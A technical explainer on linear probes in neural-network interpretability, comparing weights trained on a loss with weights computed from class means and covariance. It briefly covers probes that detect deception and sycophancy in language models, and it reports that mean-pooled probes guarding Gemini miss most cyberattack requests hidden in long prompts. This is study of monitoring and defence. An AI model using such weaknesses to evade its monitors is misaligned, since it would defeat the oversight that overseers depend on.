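# Linear probes in interpretability: weights trained on a loss and weights computed from class geometry

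## What a probe is and where its weights come from

A linear probe is a small classifier that sorts examples using the numbers inside a neural network. Its input is what the network has computed partway through processing an example, such as a photograph or a sentence, rather than the example itself. If the probe sorts new examples well, those numbers must carry some information about the categories. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, named the tool and compared it to a thermometer, but Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, traces the practice back to studies of word vectors from 2015.

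A probe is a list of weights, one for each number it reads. Most researchers find the weights by training, but others calculate them directly from where the categories lie, for instance from each category's average. The two methods can sort examples about equally well and still pick out different directions inside the network, which is a problem when people treat the direction as a discovery about the network.

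### Layers, activations and frozen networks

A neural network computes in stages called layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, combines them using weights learned in training, and outputs a new list. An activation is the list that one layer produces for one input. A list of d numbers is a point in d-dimensional space, so activations can lie close together, form clusters, or differ along a direction.

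Much recent work probes language models built on the transformer design. A transformer splits its text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a separate vector, or list of numbers, for each one. Every layer adds two things to a token's vector: information that a component called attention gathers from other tokens, and the output of a small network, the MLP, that works on that token alone. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the sum, with h for the vector and ℓ for the layer, as

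h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention(ℓ) + MLP(ℓ)

The residual stream is the running total that each layer adds to. For a language model, "the activation at layer 15" usually means this total at one token, after layer 15 has added to it.

A model produces an activation at every layer for each token, so there are many to choose from. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) uses Gemma 2-2B, a small Google model with 26 layers, so a ten-token question yields 260 activations of 2,304 numbers each. Some researchers build a probe for every layer, and often for every position. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, first narrowed the choice by giving LLaMA-2-13B prompts that ended in a true or a false statement, swapping activations between them one position at a time, and seeing where a swap shifted the model's true-or-false answer. They then used the layer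 15 activation at the punctuation mark that ends each statement. The position matters because, when they plotted activations from the statement's last word instead, the points sometimes grouped by that word, with statements ending in "China" together whether true or false.

The network's weights stay frozen throughout, and nothing the probe computes flows back into the network. The researcher runs the network on each input, saves the activations, and labels them with the answer the probe should give. Belinkov stresses that one dataset is used to train the network and another is used for the probe, and that the probe's labels need not concern the network's own task. For example, a researcher can probe a network that rates the sentiment of a text for parts of speech.

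Researchers then split the labelled activations into at least two sets. They use the training set to choose the weights and a separate test set to measure how well those weights work. Testing on new examples is necessary because, given 500 activations of 2,304 numbers each, some linear classifier will almost always classify all 500 correctly, even if the labels were assigned by coin toss.

### A linear classifier worked by hand

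For two classes, a linear classifier multiplies each number in the activation x by its weight, adds the products, and adds a constant b:

score = w·x + b

A positive score means one class and a negative score means the other. The weight vector w is the probe's direction, and only movement along it changes an activation's score. The constant b only sets where along that direction the boundary between the classes falls.

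Suppose activations held just two numbers, and eight statements, four false and four true, gave the values below. The last two columns show the scores from two probes.

| Statement | Activation | w = (1, 0), b = −4.5 | w = (1, −1), b = −2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| false | (0, 1) | −4.5 | −3.5 |
| false | (1, 0) | −3.5 | −1.5 |
| false | (3, 4) | −1.5 | −3.5 |
| false | (4, 3) | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| true | (5, 1) | 0.5 | 1.5 |
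| true | (6, 0) | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| true | (8, 4) | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| true | (9, 3) | 4.5 | 3.5 |

For the activation (8, 4), the right-hand probe computes 1×8 + (−1)×4 − 2.5 = 1.5, which is positive, so it classifies the statement as true. Both probes classify all eight statements correctly, but their directions are 45 degrees apart, and they disagree on a new statement with activation (5, 4). The left-hand probe outputs 0.5 (true) and the right-hand probe outputs −1.5 (false).

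Two statistics describe where the classes lie. The class mean is the average activation of the examples that carry one label, here (2, 2) for the false statements and (7, 2) for the true ones. The within-class covariance describes how activations scatter around their own class mean. Subtracting the means leaves the same four remainders in each class: (2, 1), (1, 2), (−1, −2) and (−2, −1). The average square of the first number is 2.5, the average square of the second is also 2.5, and the average product of the two is 2, which gives the matrix

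[ 2.5  2 ]
[ 2  2.5 ]

The off-diagonal 2s mean that the two numbers tend to rise and fall together within a class, so each cluster is long and thin and slopes upwards. The direction (1, −1) runs across the narrow width of each cluster, so the right-hand probe's scores span half as wide a range within each class as the left-hand probe's. In Gemma 2-2B, the corresponding matrix would have more than five million entries.

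With three or more classes, the probe has a weight vector and a constant for each class, computes a score for each, and picks the class with the highest score. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) describes two ways to train these vectors. It prefers fitting them all together, so that the classes compete, to fitting each class separately against the rest. When the vectors are fitted together, adding the same vector to every class's weights changes no decision, so only the differences between the class vectors have a definite meaning.

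A probe's accuracy is the share of test examples it classifies correctly. It should be compared with a baseline, and 50 percent is often the wrong one. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B conflicting instructions from a developer and a user, then used probes on its activations to predict which side's instruction the model would follow. Their best probe reached a balanced accuracy of 0.97, a measure that averages the accuracy on each class so that a common class can't dominate. But a classifier without activations reached 0.80 using only the kind of instruction, how each side had phrased it, and which side had asked for what.

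AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures ranking instead. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 means the ranking is no better than chance. AUROC depends only on how the scores compare with one another, so the constant b doesn't affect it. If the left-hand probe in the table had b = −0.5, it would classify three of the false statements as true and its accuracy would fall to 5 out of 8, but its AUROC would still be 1. A probe with w = (0, 1) would have an AUROC of 0.5, because the second number has the same four values in both classes.

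### Fitting the weights or computing them

Each probe in the table comes from a standard method. Subtracting the mean of the false class from the mean of the true class gives (5, 0), which scales to the left-hand probe's direction, (1, 0). The right-hand probe uses the line that leaves the widest gap between the two classes. Logistic regression, the usual way to train a probe, converges to that same line when the classes are separable, as Marks and Tegmark point out, provided that no penalty limits the size of the weights.

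A trained probe gets its weights from a loss, which measures how wrong its predictions are on the training set. An algorithm adjusts the weights until the loss stops falling. A geometry-based probe has no loss, and its weights are computed by formula from statistics of each class, such as means, covariances or the directions of greatest variation. According to *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), the difference of means depends only on the class centres, whereas logistic regression optimises over all the training activations and can find a better separation when the centres are misleading.

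Some papers treat probes computed from class means as free of learning. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) describes its difference-of-means probe as having "no learned weights", and takes its success as a test of whether truth exists as "a pure geometric property" of the activations. No optimiser runs, but the means still come from labelled training examples. If the labels in those examples correlate with something other than truth, the means will pick that up too.

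The two recipes often give different directions in real models, as they do in the table above. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (Tehenan, Moya and colleagues, 2025) states that a trained probe's direction for a class approximates the class mean minus the mean of everything else. This approximation is reasonable when the clusters are about equally wide in every direction. The usual measure of agreement is cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles.

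In *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations*, Yao, Anand and colleagues (2026) probed two large language models for whether a question was rhetorical. They used logistic regression, a second trained probe with a different loss, and the difference of means. The two trained probes had a cosine close to 1, so the choice of loss hardly mattered. On questions from Reddit, the difference of means separated the classes nearly as well as the trained probes did, but its cosine with them was only about 0.5, an angle of about 60 degrees. The probes also ranked individual questions differently. When Yao and colleagues compared the fifth of the questions that each probe ranked most rhetorical, the questions on both lists made up only about a quarter of all the questions on either list.

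Other reports of the same effect need more careful reading. Balp-Straffon and colleagues found an average cosine of 0.07 between logistic regression and the difference of means. They describe their probes as equally accurate, but the peak accuracies were 0.92 and 0.81, at different layers. Since 0.81 barely beats the 0.80 available without any activations, it is not surprising that the weaker probe points in a different direction. Galeone and colleagues found a cosine of 0.11, about 83 degrees, between two directions that both separated real entities from invented ones almost perfectly. One was a difference of means, and the other came from the model's output weights for hand-picked words such as "Unfortunately". Their result shows that many directions can separate the same classes in 2,304 dimensions, but it does not compare a trained probe with one computed from class geometry.

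The choice between training a probe's weights and computing them from class geometry matters because researchers interpret both the probe's accuracy and its direction. They take high accuracy as evidence that the network encodes a property, and they take the direction as the way the network encodes it, sometimes adding that direction to the activations to change what the network does. If two probes have similar accuracy but their directions are 60 degrees apart, their accuracy doesn't show which direction, if either, matches how the network encodes the property.

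### Whether information is decodable, used or known

Even the first reading is narrower than it seems. Writers can take a successful probe as evidence for three different claims about a network, and they easily confuse these claims.

The modest claim is that the property is linearly decodable, meaning that some linear probe can recover it from the activations. Probe accuracy on new examples tests this claim directly. Linear decodability depends on the form of the information as well as its presence. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, give the example of the retina, whose output signals contain the identity of the object in view, but in a form that no linear decoder can extract until the brain has processed the signals further. So a linear probe that fails does not show that the information is missing.

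A stronger claim is that the network uses the information to produce its output. The probe's score doesn't test this, because the probe and the network don't interact after the researcher has saved the activations. Belinkov notes that the original task is no longer involved at that point. Barez and colleagues note that an activation can hold information left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses. Baker and colleagues make a similar point with a rat in a maze, whose brain might carry perfectly decodable detail about the texture of the walls that has no bearing on finding the food. To test for use, a researcher has to intervene by changing the activation during a run of the network and checking whether the output changes. If it doesn't, the result is still ambiguous, since the network may hold a second copy of the information elsewhere.

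The word "representation" tends to blur these two claims. Baker and colleagues note that many machine-learning researchers apply it to any internal state that carries information. On the philosopher Jacqueline Harding's stricter account, which *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) summarises, activations that carry information about a property represent it only if the network uses that information for its task and the activations can also misrepresent the property.

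The boldest claim is that the network knows what the probe reads out. *Are language models rational?* (2024) relies on the widely accepted principle that knowing something requires believing it, and warns against confusing what a model knows with what people can learn by examining it. Probes make that confusion easy because the person who trains one does learn something. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose four conditions, each a matter of degree, for calling an internal state belief-like. What the probe reads out should be accurate where the model ought to be right, coherent across rephrasings and logical combinations, and uniform across subjects, and the model should use it.

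Accuracy on one dataset satisfies only part of the first condition. Herrmann and Levinstein re-examined probes that other researchers had trained to tell true statements from false ones. These probes were more than 80 percent accurate on a set of common facts. The original training data included sentences like "Paris is the capital of France" but no negations like "Paris is not the capital of France". When the probes were tested on negated sentences, accuracy fell to between 40 and 60 percent, even for probes trained on some other negations.

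## The trained probe of Alain and Bengio

Alain and Bengio studied image-classification networks, each ending in a linear classifier that computes a score for each class and turns the scores into probabilities. They attached a separate classifier of the same form, called a probe, to every earlier layer and trained each probe to predict the same classes. The probes' error rates show how easy the classes are to tell apart at each layer.

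### One classifier for every layer

For layer k, with activation h_k, the probe computes

f(h_k) = softmax(W h_k + b)

W holds the class weight vectors and b holds the constants, so W h_k + b is the list of class scores. Softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, so the outputs are positive and add up to 1. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

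The loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the probe assigns to the correct class, averaged over the training examples. In the example, the loss is 0.41 if the first class is correct and 2.41 if the third is. With two classes, the probe reduces to logistic regression.

Training adjusts each weight using its gradient, which measures how much the loss would change if that weight changed slightly. Ordinarily, gradients pass backwards through all the layers. Alain and Bengio let the probe's gradients reach W and b but blocked them from passing back into the network, so they could train probes alongside the network without influencing it. Each layer's probe has its own W and b.

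Once a network has finished training, probes train much faster from saved activations. On ResNet-50, a 50-layer image classifier, Alain and Bengio could process about 100 images a second when they ran the network and about 6,000 a second when they read saved activations.

Alain and Bengio chose linear probes partly because the loss is then convex, so training can't get stuck in a poor local minimum. A poor result should therefore reflect the layer rather than bad luck in training. Other researchers had suggested probes with several layers, but they thought this premature because the loss would no longer be convex.

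### Less information that is easier to read

The method came from a puzzle about information. Suppose a network has to decide whether a photograph of the savannah contains a lion. The answer contains at most one bit of information, and if the photograph determines the answer, that bit is already in the pixels. Each layer computes its output from the previous layer's output alone, so it can lose information about the lion but can't add any.

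The data processing inequality states this formally. If Z depends on X only through Y, then

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

where I is mutual information, the amount that knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. With X as the correct label, Y as one layer's activation and Z as the next layer's, the inequality implies that no layer holds more information about the label than the layer before it. By this measure the raw pixels are at least as good as any layer. But linear probes do worst on the pixels and best near the end of the network.

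The contradiction disappears once we distinguish information from the ease of extracting it. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a picture of a lion next to a page of raw computer code for the image. The code contains more information, but a person could recognize the danger in time only from the picture.

A smaller example shows how a layer can lose information and still help a linear classifier. Suppose an activation holds two numbers, each 1 or −1, and the label is "yes" when they match. No linear classifier gets more than three of the four combinations right. If the next layer multiplies the two numbers, its output is 1 for "yes" and −1 for "no", and a single weight classifies every case correctly. The product contains less information than the pair, because two 1s and two −1s both give 1.

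A probe's accuracy therefore measures how well a linear classifier can separate the classes, and it can rise from one layer to the next even as the information about the classes falls. It is not guaranteed to rise at every layer. The network's training loss rewards linear separability only at the last layer, so any separability in earlier layers is a by-product.

### What the probes found in image networks

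Alain and Bengio started with a small network for MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. It had two convolutional layers, which apply the same small filter across the image, and two fully connected layers. They placed probes before and after almost every operation.

Before training, when all the network's weights were random, the probes' test error fell from 8 percent at the input to 2 percent at the later layers. The biggest drop came at the first ReLU, an operation that replaces negative numbers with zero. Low probe error alone therefore doesn't prove that a network has learned anything. After training, the error fell at every step except one, where it rose slightly.

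ResNet-50 was a harder test. It sorts ImageNet photographs into 1,000 categories, so random guessing is wrong 99.9 percent of the time. The network has 16 blocks, and each adds a correction to the previous block's output. A block's output has many channels, each a grid of numbers covering the image. Alain and Bengio reduced each grid to one number before training the probe. The table gives the error on validation images, which the probes had not trained on.

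| Position | Numbers the probe reads | Error, from first to last block in the group |
|---|---|---|
| Input image | 3 | 0.99 |
| Blocks 1–3 | 256 | 0.94 to 0.88 |
| Blocks 4–7 | 512 | 0.87 to 0.76 |
| Blocks 8–13 | 1,024 | 0.77 to 0.51 |
| Blocks 14–16 | 2,048 | 0.41 to 0.31 |

The only increase in the sequence is from 0.76 to 0.77, between blocks 7 and 8. Later probes also have more inputs, which could explain some of the improvement but not most of it, because 0.53 of the total fall of 0.68 happened within groups of blocks where the number of inputs stayed the same.

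Malashin, Yachnaya and Mullin (2025), in *Hypernym Bias*, repeated the experiment on versions of ResNet-50 saved at different points in training. They tested whether early layers were enough for broad categories such as animals and artefacts, which the network learns to distinguish long before it can tell individual classes apart. Later layers gave better accuracy for both broad and narrow categories.

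This steady improvement applies to the classes a network learns to output, but not to every property someone might probe for. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) used difference-of-means probes to find which of Llama-3.1-8B's 32 layers was best for detecting each of three behaviours. The best layer was 12 for deception, 19 for sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief) and 20 for whether a conversation had high stakes. A language model's last layers prepare its prediction of the next token, so there is little reason to expect deception to be easiest to detect there.

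Alain and Bengio also probed Inception v3, another ImageNet classifier. Some of its layers output hundreds of thousands of numbers or more, and with 1,000 classes a single probe could take up several gigabytes, more than the network itself. They therefore gave each probe only 1,000 randomly chosen numbers from its layer. After two weeks of training, the probes' error again fell steadily with depth.

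Alain and Bengio acknowledged that the comparison was not entirely fair, because a layer with 4,000 outputs kept a quarter of them while one with 426,320 kept about one in 426. Most layers were at least roughly comparable, since 13 of the 17 had more than 100,000 outputs. The probes also confirmed a suspicion that the extra output branch Inception v3 uses during training made slightly better predictions than the main branch early on.

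In their last experiment, Alain and Bengio used probes to find a fault. They built a network of 128 fully connected layers to classify MNIST digits, which is so deep that it would normally fail to train. Then they added a skip connection, a direct route that carried the input past the first 64 layers. The network now trained, and the loss did not reveal a problem. But the probes showed that training had bypassed the first 64 layers, which carried no useful signal even though their weights were not zero.

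### Where gradient descent ends up

Convexity guarantees that any local minimum is global, but not that a minimum exists. Suppose some linear classifier gets every training example right. Doubling all its weights and constants doubles every score, which pushes the probability of each correct answer closer to 1 and lowers the loss. With repeated doubling, the loss approaches zero without reaching it, so no finite weights minimize it.

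This situation is rare when there are many more examples than numbers in each activation. ImageNet has over a million training images, and Alain and Bengio's ResNet-50 probes use at most 2,048 numbers per image. The situation is common with language models. Bajwa and Poesio, for example, trained their deception probes on fewer than 500 examples, and each activation in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 numbers. *Risk Bounds for Over-parameterized Maximum Margin Classification on Sub-Gaussian Mixtures* (2021) notes that so few examples in so many dimensions are very likely to be separable.

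The weights then grow forever, but their direction settles down. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that after t steps of gradient descent the weights are approximately

w(t) ≈ ŵ log t

where ŵ is the maximum-margin vector, the one that leaves the widest gap between the classes. Nothing in the loss mentions a gap. It comes from the way the loss weights the examples. Once a score is well on the correct side, its influence on the next step shrinks by a factor of e for every extra point. An example with a score of 5 has about 150 times as much influence as one with a score of 10. As the weights grow, the examples nearest the boundary dominate, and these are the ones that determine the widest gap.

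The same result holds with more than two classes. Soudry and colleagues showed that the class weight vectors approach the smallest set for which each example's correct class outscores every other class by at least 1.

The eight statements in the earlier worked example show how the direction changes along the way. There, the difference of means pointed along (1, 0) and the widest-gap direction was (1, −1), 45 degrees away. If w can have only a certain length, the direction with the lowest logistic loss depends on that length:

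| Length of w | Angle between the best direction and the difference of means |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3° |
| 1 | 24° |
| 10 | 42° |
| No limit | 45° (approached, never reached) |

All of these probes classify the eight statements perfectly. When the weights are tiny, every statement has almost the same influence, and the best direction is nearly the difference of means. When the weights are large, only the statements closest to the boundary affect the direction.

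If gradient descent starts with all the weights at zero and the classes are the same size, its first step points exactly along the difference of the class means. The trained probe therefore starts in the same direction as a probe computed from those means, then rotates away from that direction as training continues.

The rotation is very slow. For almost every dataset, the distance to the maximum-margin direction shrinks in proportion to 1/log t, so halving it requires squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million. The loss falls much faster, roughly as 1/t. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the optimiser in late training as "increasing the norm while slowly rotating the direction", where the norm is the length of w. The probe's direction can therefore still be changing when the training curve looks flat.

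### Settings that change the answer

Alain and Bengio reasoned about an optimal probe so they could ignore the details of training. On separable data no optimal probe exists, and the direction of the trained probe depends on those details.

Early stopping is one of them. It ends training when performance on a validation set stops improving, and Alain and Bengio used it for their MNIST probes. The stopping point can depend on whether performance is measured by error or by loss. Soudry and colleagues trained an image network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. Between epochs 50 and 4,000 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), its validation error fell from 12.4 to 8.9 percent, while its validation loss more than doubled, from 0.52 to 1.18. The network made fewer mistakes, but its growing weights made it more confident in the ones that remained. The same mathematics applies to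 a linear probe. Stopping when the validation loss starts to rise can leave the probe's direction closer to the difference of means than stopping when the error levels off.

A ridge penalty has a related effect. It adds λ times the squared length of the weights to the loss, which gives the loss a finite minimum even on separable data. A very large λ makes the weights tiny and pushes their direction towards the difference of means, as in the first row of the table. As λ shrinks towards zero, the direction approaches the maximum-margin one. Soudry and colleagues note that for any fixed λ above zero, the solution is generally not the maximum-margin vector.

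λ has no agreed value. Bajwa and Poesio set it to 10, the value used in an earlier deception study by Apollo Research, a group that evaluates AI models for deceptive behaviour. The open research group EleutherAI tried four strengths of weight decay, a closely related setting, and chose among them by cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on part of the data and tests on the rest, using a different split each time.

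The effect of a given λ depends on the scale of the activations. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, measured the variance of activations within a class, averaged over all dimensions. It was about 0.01 in Llama-3.1-8B and between 4,000 and 7,000 in Gemma-3-12B. For the scores to have the same spread in both models, the weights would have to be over 600 times as large in Llama as in Gemma, which would make the penalty at least about 400,000 times as large. The same λ could therefore overwhelm the loss in Llama and have almost no effect in Gemma.

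Standardising the activations removes this problem. For each dimension, the researcher subtracts the training-set mean and divides by the training-set standard deviation. Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) did this in *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* because variances differed so much between layers that training might work better on some than on others, making the layers hard to compare.

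They point out that standardising can't change whether two classes are linearly separable. It can change which separating direction training finds, though. If one dimension's values become 20 times larger, a weight one-twentieth the size has the same effect and its penalty is 400 times smaller, so the probe will rely more on that dimension. The width of the gap between classes also depends on scale, so standardising can change the maximum-margin direction too.

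The choice of optimiser can also affect the direction a probe learns. The maximum-margin theorem covers plain gradient descent, but many researchers train probes with Adam or its variant AdamW, which adjust the step size separately for each weight. Soudry and colleagues ran Adam for two million epochs on a two-dimensional example. The resulting classifier separated the classes perfectly, but its direction differed from the maximum-margin one.

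This can affect accuracy as well. EleutherAI trained probes on activations averaged over a text and found that the probes did better with LBFGS, an optimiser that estimates the curvature of the loss, than with AdamW. If the loss has a single minimum, two optimisers that reach it will give the same probe. The difference therefore suggests that AdamW had not reached the minimum, or that the loss had none.

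Alain and Bengio reduced the number of features when they probed Inception v3, and they recommended doing so partly to stop probes from fitting random labels. Reducing the features also changes what a probe can find, because the discarded features may contain relevant information.

Theodoridis and colleagues tested this with simulated street scenes that differed in only one respect, such as which way a pedestrian was facing. They probed small models that answer questions about images. These models divide an image into patches and compute an activation for each one, and averaging over all the patches discards where things are. Low accuracy on the average therefore shows only that the individual patches don't encode the answer linearly. When they averaged the left and right parts of the image separately and gave the probe both averages, it could sometimes recover spatial properties, especially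 for nearby objects, so the network had kept that information in the arrangement of the patches.

### Probes that read a whole text

Text raises the same problem of reduction, because a language model produces a separate activation for every token. If the label belongs to a whole message, the probe needs a way to combine these activations, called pooling.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a general scheme that covers most current probes. The paper's probes are meant to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini, Google's language model. Each probe reads the activations from one layer near the middle of the model. It may first transform each token's activation, for instance with a small neural network. It then gives each token a score and pools the scores into one number. If that number is above a chosen threshold,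 the probe flags the prompt.

The linear probe skips the transformation. It scores each token with the same weight vector w and takes the average:

f = (w·x₁ + w·x₂ + … + w·xₙ) / n

Because the scores are linear, the average of the token scores equals w multiplied by the average activation. Averaging the scores is therefore the same as applying Alain and Bengio's probe to the average activation. A last-token probe is also linear, since it uses only the last token's activation. The loss stays convex for both probes.

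Other forms of pooling give this up. Suppose a probe gives six tokens the scores −1, −1, 5, 3, −1 and −1, and suppose 94 more tokens with a score of −1 follow them. The results would be:

| Pooling | After 6 tokens | After 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | −1 | −1 |
| Mean | 0.67 | −0.90 |
| Highest moving average | 2.56 | 2.56 |
| Maximum | 5 | 5 |

The moving average here gives half its weight to the current score and half to the previous average. With a threshold of zero, the mean flags the short text and misses the long one, although both contain the same suspicious tokens. This is a serious weakness for Gemini, whose prompts can contain up to about a million tokens. A 10,000-token request would be 1 percent of such a prompt. In Kramár and colleagues' tests, the mean-pooled linear probe missed 99.13 percent of the attacks in long prompts.

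The maximum has the opposite weakness, in that a long harmless text is more likely to trigger a false alarm because adding tokens can never lower the score. Kramár and colleagues also tried a compromise that takes the highest average score over any window of ten tokens, so that one stray token has less effect.

The table understates how much of the text the last token can represent. Through attention, its activation already contains information from earlier tokens, so its score can reflect the whole text. But *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) argues that one activation holds only a compressed version of the context, and that pooling can recover information that no single position contains.

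An attention probe learns how much weight to give each token instead of following a fixed rule. The simplest version has two vectors, q and v. It computes q·x for each token, uses softmax to turn the results into weights that add up to 1, and takes the weighted average of the scores v·x. If q is zero, every token counts equally and the result is the mean. Training adjusts q and v together, which makes the loss non-convex, so the starting values can affect the result. Kramár and colleagues put a small neural network in front of their attention probes and trained each type of probe from 100 random starting points, keeping the one with the lowest validation loss. They found that the type of probe mattered far more than the starting point.

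The best kind of pooling varies across studies. Max pooling takes the highest value of each dimension across the tokens before any scoring. Sadeghi and Becker found that using the last token beat max pooling for both truthfulness and sentiment in all three models they tested. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) probed for environmental, social and governance topics, and found that the last token worked best for the environmental task and max pooling for the other two. EleutherAI found that averaging beat the last token on one collection of datasets and lost to it on another.

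Bajwa and Poesio trained logistic regression and difference-of-means probes with several kinds of pooling and tested them on data unlike the training set. For high-stakes conversations, the three probes that used every token had AUROCs between 0.74 and 0.77, while both last-token probes scored about 0.69. This may be because the evidence that a situation is serious can be anywhere in a conversation.

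For sycophancy, the order reversed. A last-token probe did best, with an AUROC of 0.88, and the two mean-pooled probes came last. The replies in this dataset followed a template, and the word that showed whether the model agreed with a false claim usually came at the end. Averaging mixed that word with words that were the same in every reply. The attention probe stayed competitive because it could learn to put more weight on the answer. In one example, it gave 38 percent of its weight to a single token in the answer.

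Learned pooling doesn't always find the best rule, even when it can represent that rule. EleutherAI's attention probes can give later tokens more weight, and if the weighting is strong enough they become last-token probes. But on the datasets where last-token pooling beat mean pooling, attention probes were not clearly better than last-token probes.

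## Probes computed from class means and covariance

The simplest geometry-based probe uses only the average activation of each class and assigns a new activation to the class with the closest average. Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) also accounts for how activations scatter around those averages, and under some conditions it gives the same direction as logistic regression. Varying a ridge penalty produces a range of probes between the nearest-average probe and LDA.

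### The nearest class mean

Write μ_c for the mean of class c. The nearest-class-mean probe picks the class with the smallest squared distance from the activation x:

|x − μ_c|² = |x|² − 2 μ_c·x + |μ_c|²

The term |x|² is the same for every class, so it can't affect the choice. Dropping it and dividing the rest by −2 turns the smallest distance into the largest score:

score_c = μ_c·x − ½|μ_c|²

This is a linear classifier. Its weight vector for class c is μ_c, and its constant is minus half the squared length of μ_c.

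In the earlier worked example with eight statements, the false statements had a mean of (2, 2) and the true statements had a mean of (7, 2). For the activation (8, 4), the false class scores 16 + 8 − 4 = 20 and the true class scores 56 + 8 − 26.5 = 37.5, so the probe classifies the statement as true.

With two classes, only the difference between the scores matters. Subtracting one from the other gives

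score = δ·(x − m), where δ = μ₊ − μ₋

and m is the point halfway between the means. This is the difference-of-means probe, which Marks and Tegmark call the mass-mean probe. They centre the activations first and leave out the constant.

*Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) scores an activation by its cosine similarity to the positive mean minus its cosine similarity to the negative mean. The sign of this score also depends on a single direction, the difference between the two means after scaling each to length 1. But cosine similarity depends on where the origin is. For the eight statements, this direction is 60 degrees away from the difference of means, and the probe misclassifies one statement. If the activations are first centred on the midpoint of the two means, the two directions coincide.

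### Correcting for scatter

Distance to the mean is a good guide when each class forms a round cluster. If the clusters are long and thin, a small step across the narrow width can be stronger evidence than a large step along the length. LDA, which the statistician Ronald Fisher introduced in 1936, corrects for this using the within-class covariance Σ:

w = Σ⁻¹δ

Multiplying by the inverse matrix Σ⁻¹ reduces the weight on directions in which activations vary a lot within a class and increases it on directions in which they vary little. For the eight statements, the resulting direction is (1, −0.8), which is 39 degrees from the difference of means and only 6 degrees from the widest-gap direction, (1, −1).

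For any number of classes, Shen and Dong (2025), in *Linear Discriminant Analysis with Gradient Optimization*, give the score as

score_c = (Σ⁻¹μ_c)·x − ½ μ_c·Σ⁻¹μ_c + log π_c

where π_c is the share of examples in class c. If Σ is the identity matrix and the classes are the same size, this is the nearest-class-mean probe again.

Marks and Tegmark describe the same correction as a change of coordinates called whitening. Multiplying every activation by Σ^(−½) shrinks the directions with high variance and stretches those with low variance, which makes the clusters round. In the new coordinates, the LDA direction is the difference of the class means.

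The LDA formula comes from a model in which each class has a Gaussian distribution, with its own mean but the same covariance. Sadeghi and Becker note that if this model is correct, no other score, linear or not, can have a higher AUROC than LDA.

### Why the best classifier tilts away from the feature

Marks and Tegmark proposed the difference of means because they thought logistic regression could miss the direction they were looking for. They argued that this could happen when a network represents truth along one direction and an unrelated feature along another that is not at right angles to it.

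Suppose truth moves a two-number activation to (1, 0) and falsehood moves it to (−1, 0). The length of the statement also moves the activation along (1, 1), by an amount that has variance 0.8 and doesn't depend on truth. Finally, each number has random noise with variance 0.2. Within each class, both numbers then have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.8:

Σ = [ 1  0.8 ]
    [ 0.8  1 ]

A false statement whose length adds 1.5 to both numbers has the activation (0.5, 1.5), apart from noise. The difference-of-means probe uses only the first number, which is positive, so it wrongly classifies the statement as true. LDA uses the direction (1, −0.8) and gets 0.5 − 1.2 = −0.7, so it correctly classifies the statement as false. Its direction is almost at right angles to (1, 1), so length barely affects the score.

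The logistic regression direction tilts for the same reason, which Marks and Tegmark illustrated with the maximum-margin direction on separable data. The tilt improves classification, but the direction is no longer the one along which truth moves the activation. The difference of means recovers that direction because length shifts both class means equally, so subtracting one from the other cancels the shift.

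They also proved that with unlimited data from two Gaussian classes that share a covariance, logistic regression's direction is exactly Σ⁻¹δ, the same as LDA's. After whitening, the clusters are round, so by symmetry the best direction is the line joining their means, and undoing the whitening gives the LDA direction. *Exponential Family Discriminant Analysis* (Lakkapragada, 2026) derives the same form from the log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the two class probabilities. The squared terms cancel because the covariances are equal, which leaves a linear function with weights Σ⁻¹δ. Logistic regression assumes the log-odds are linear and fits the weights directly.

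Marks and Tegmark used the covariance correction only when the test statements came from the same dataset as the training statements. For other datasets, they used the plain difference of means. Their accuracy figures for "mass-mean probing" therefore come from two different probes.

Deleting the difference-of-means direction δ from the activations removes everything a linear probe could use, because it makes the class means equal. Marks and Tegmark cite a theorem by Nora Belrose and colleagues that if the class means are equal, the best linear predictor under a convex loss such as cross-entropy is a constant. Deleting any other single direction leaves the means different. In the example, deleting the LDA direction leaves enough information for 68 percent accuracy.

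This assumes that the other feature is unrelated to truth. If length adds an average of 0.5 to both numbers for true statements and subtracts 0.5 for false ones, δ becomes (3, 1), which is 18 degrees off the truth direction. Such correlations arise easily. In Marks and Tegmark's simple statements about which country a city is in, truth had a correlation of 0.85 with the log probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigned to the statement. When they inserted "not", the correlation became −0.63. A difference of means from the first dataset alone could therefore reflect plausibility as well as truth. Combining the two datasets partly cancels the effect of plausibility.

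### One family, from LDA to the difference of means

Ridge regression connects these probes. Label the examples +1 and −1, with equal numbers of each, and choose w and b to minimise

average of (w·x + b − y)² + λ|w|²

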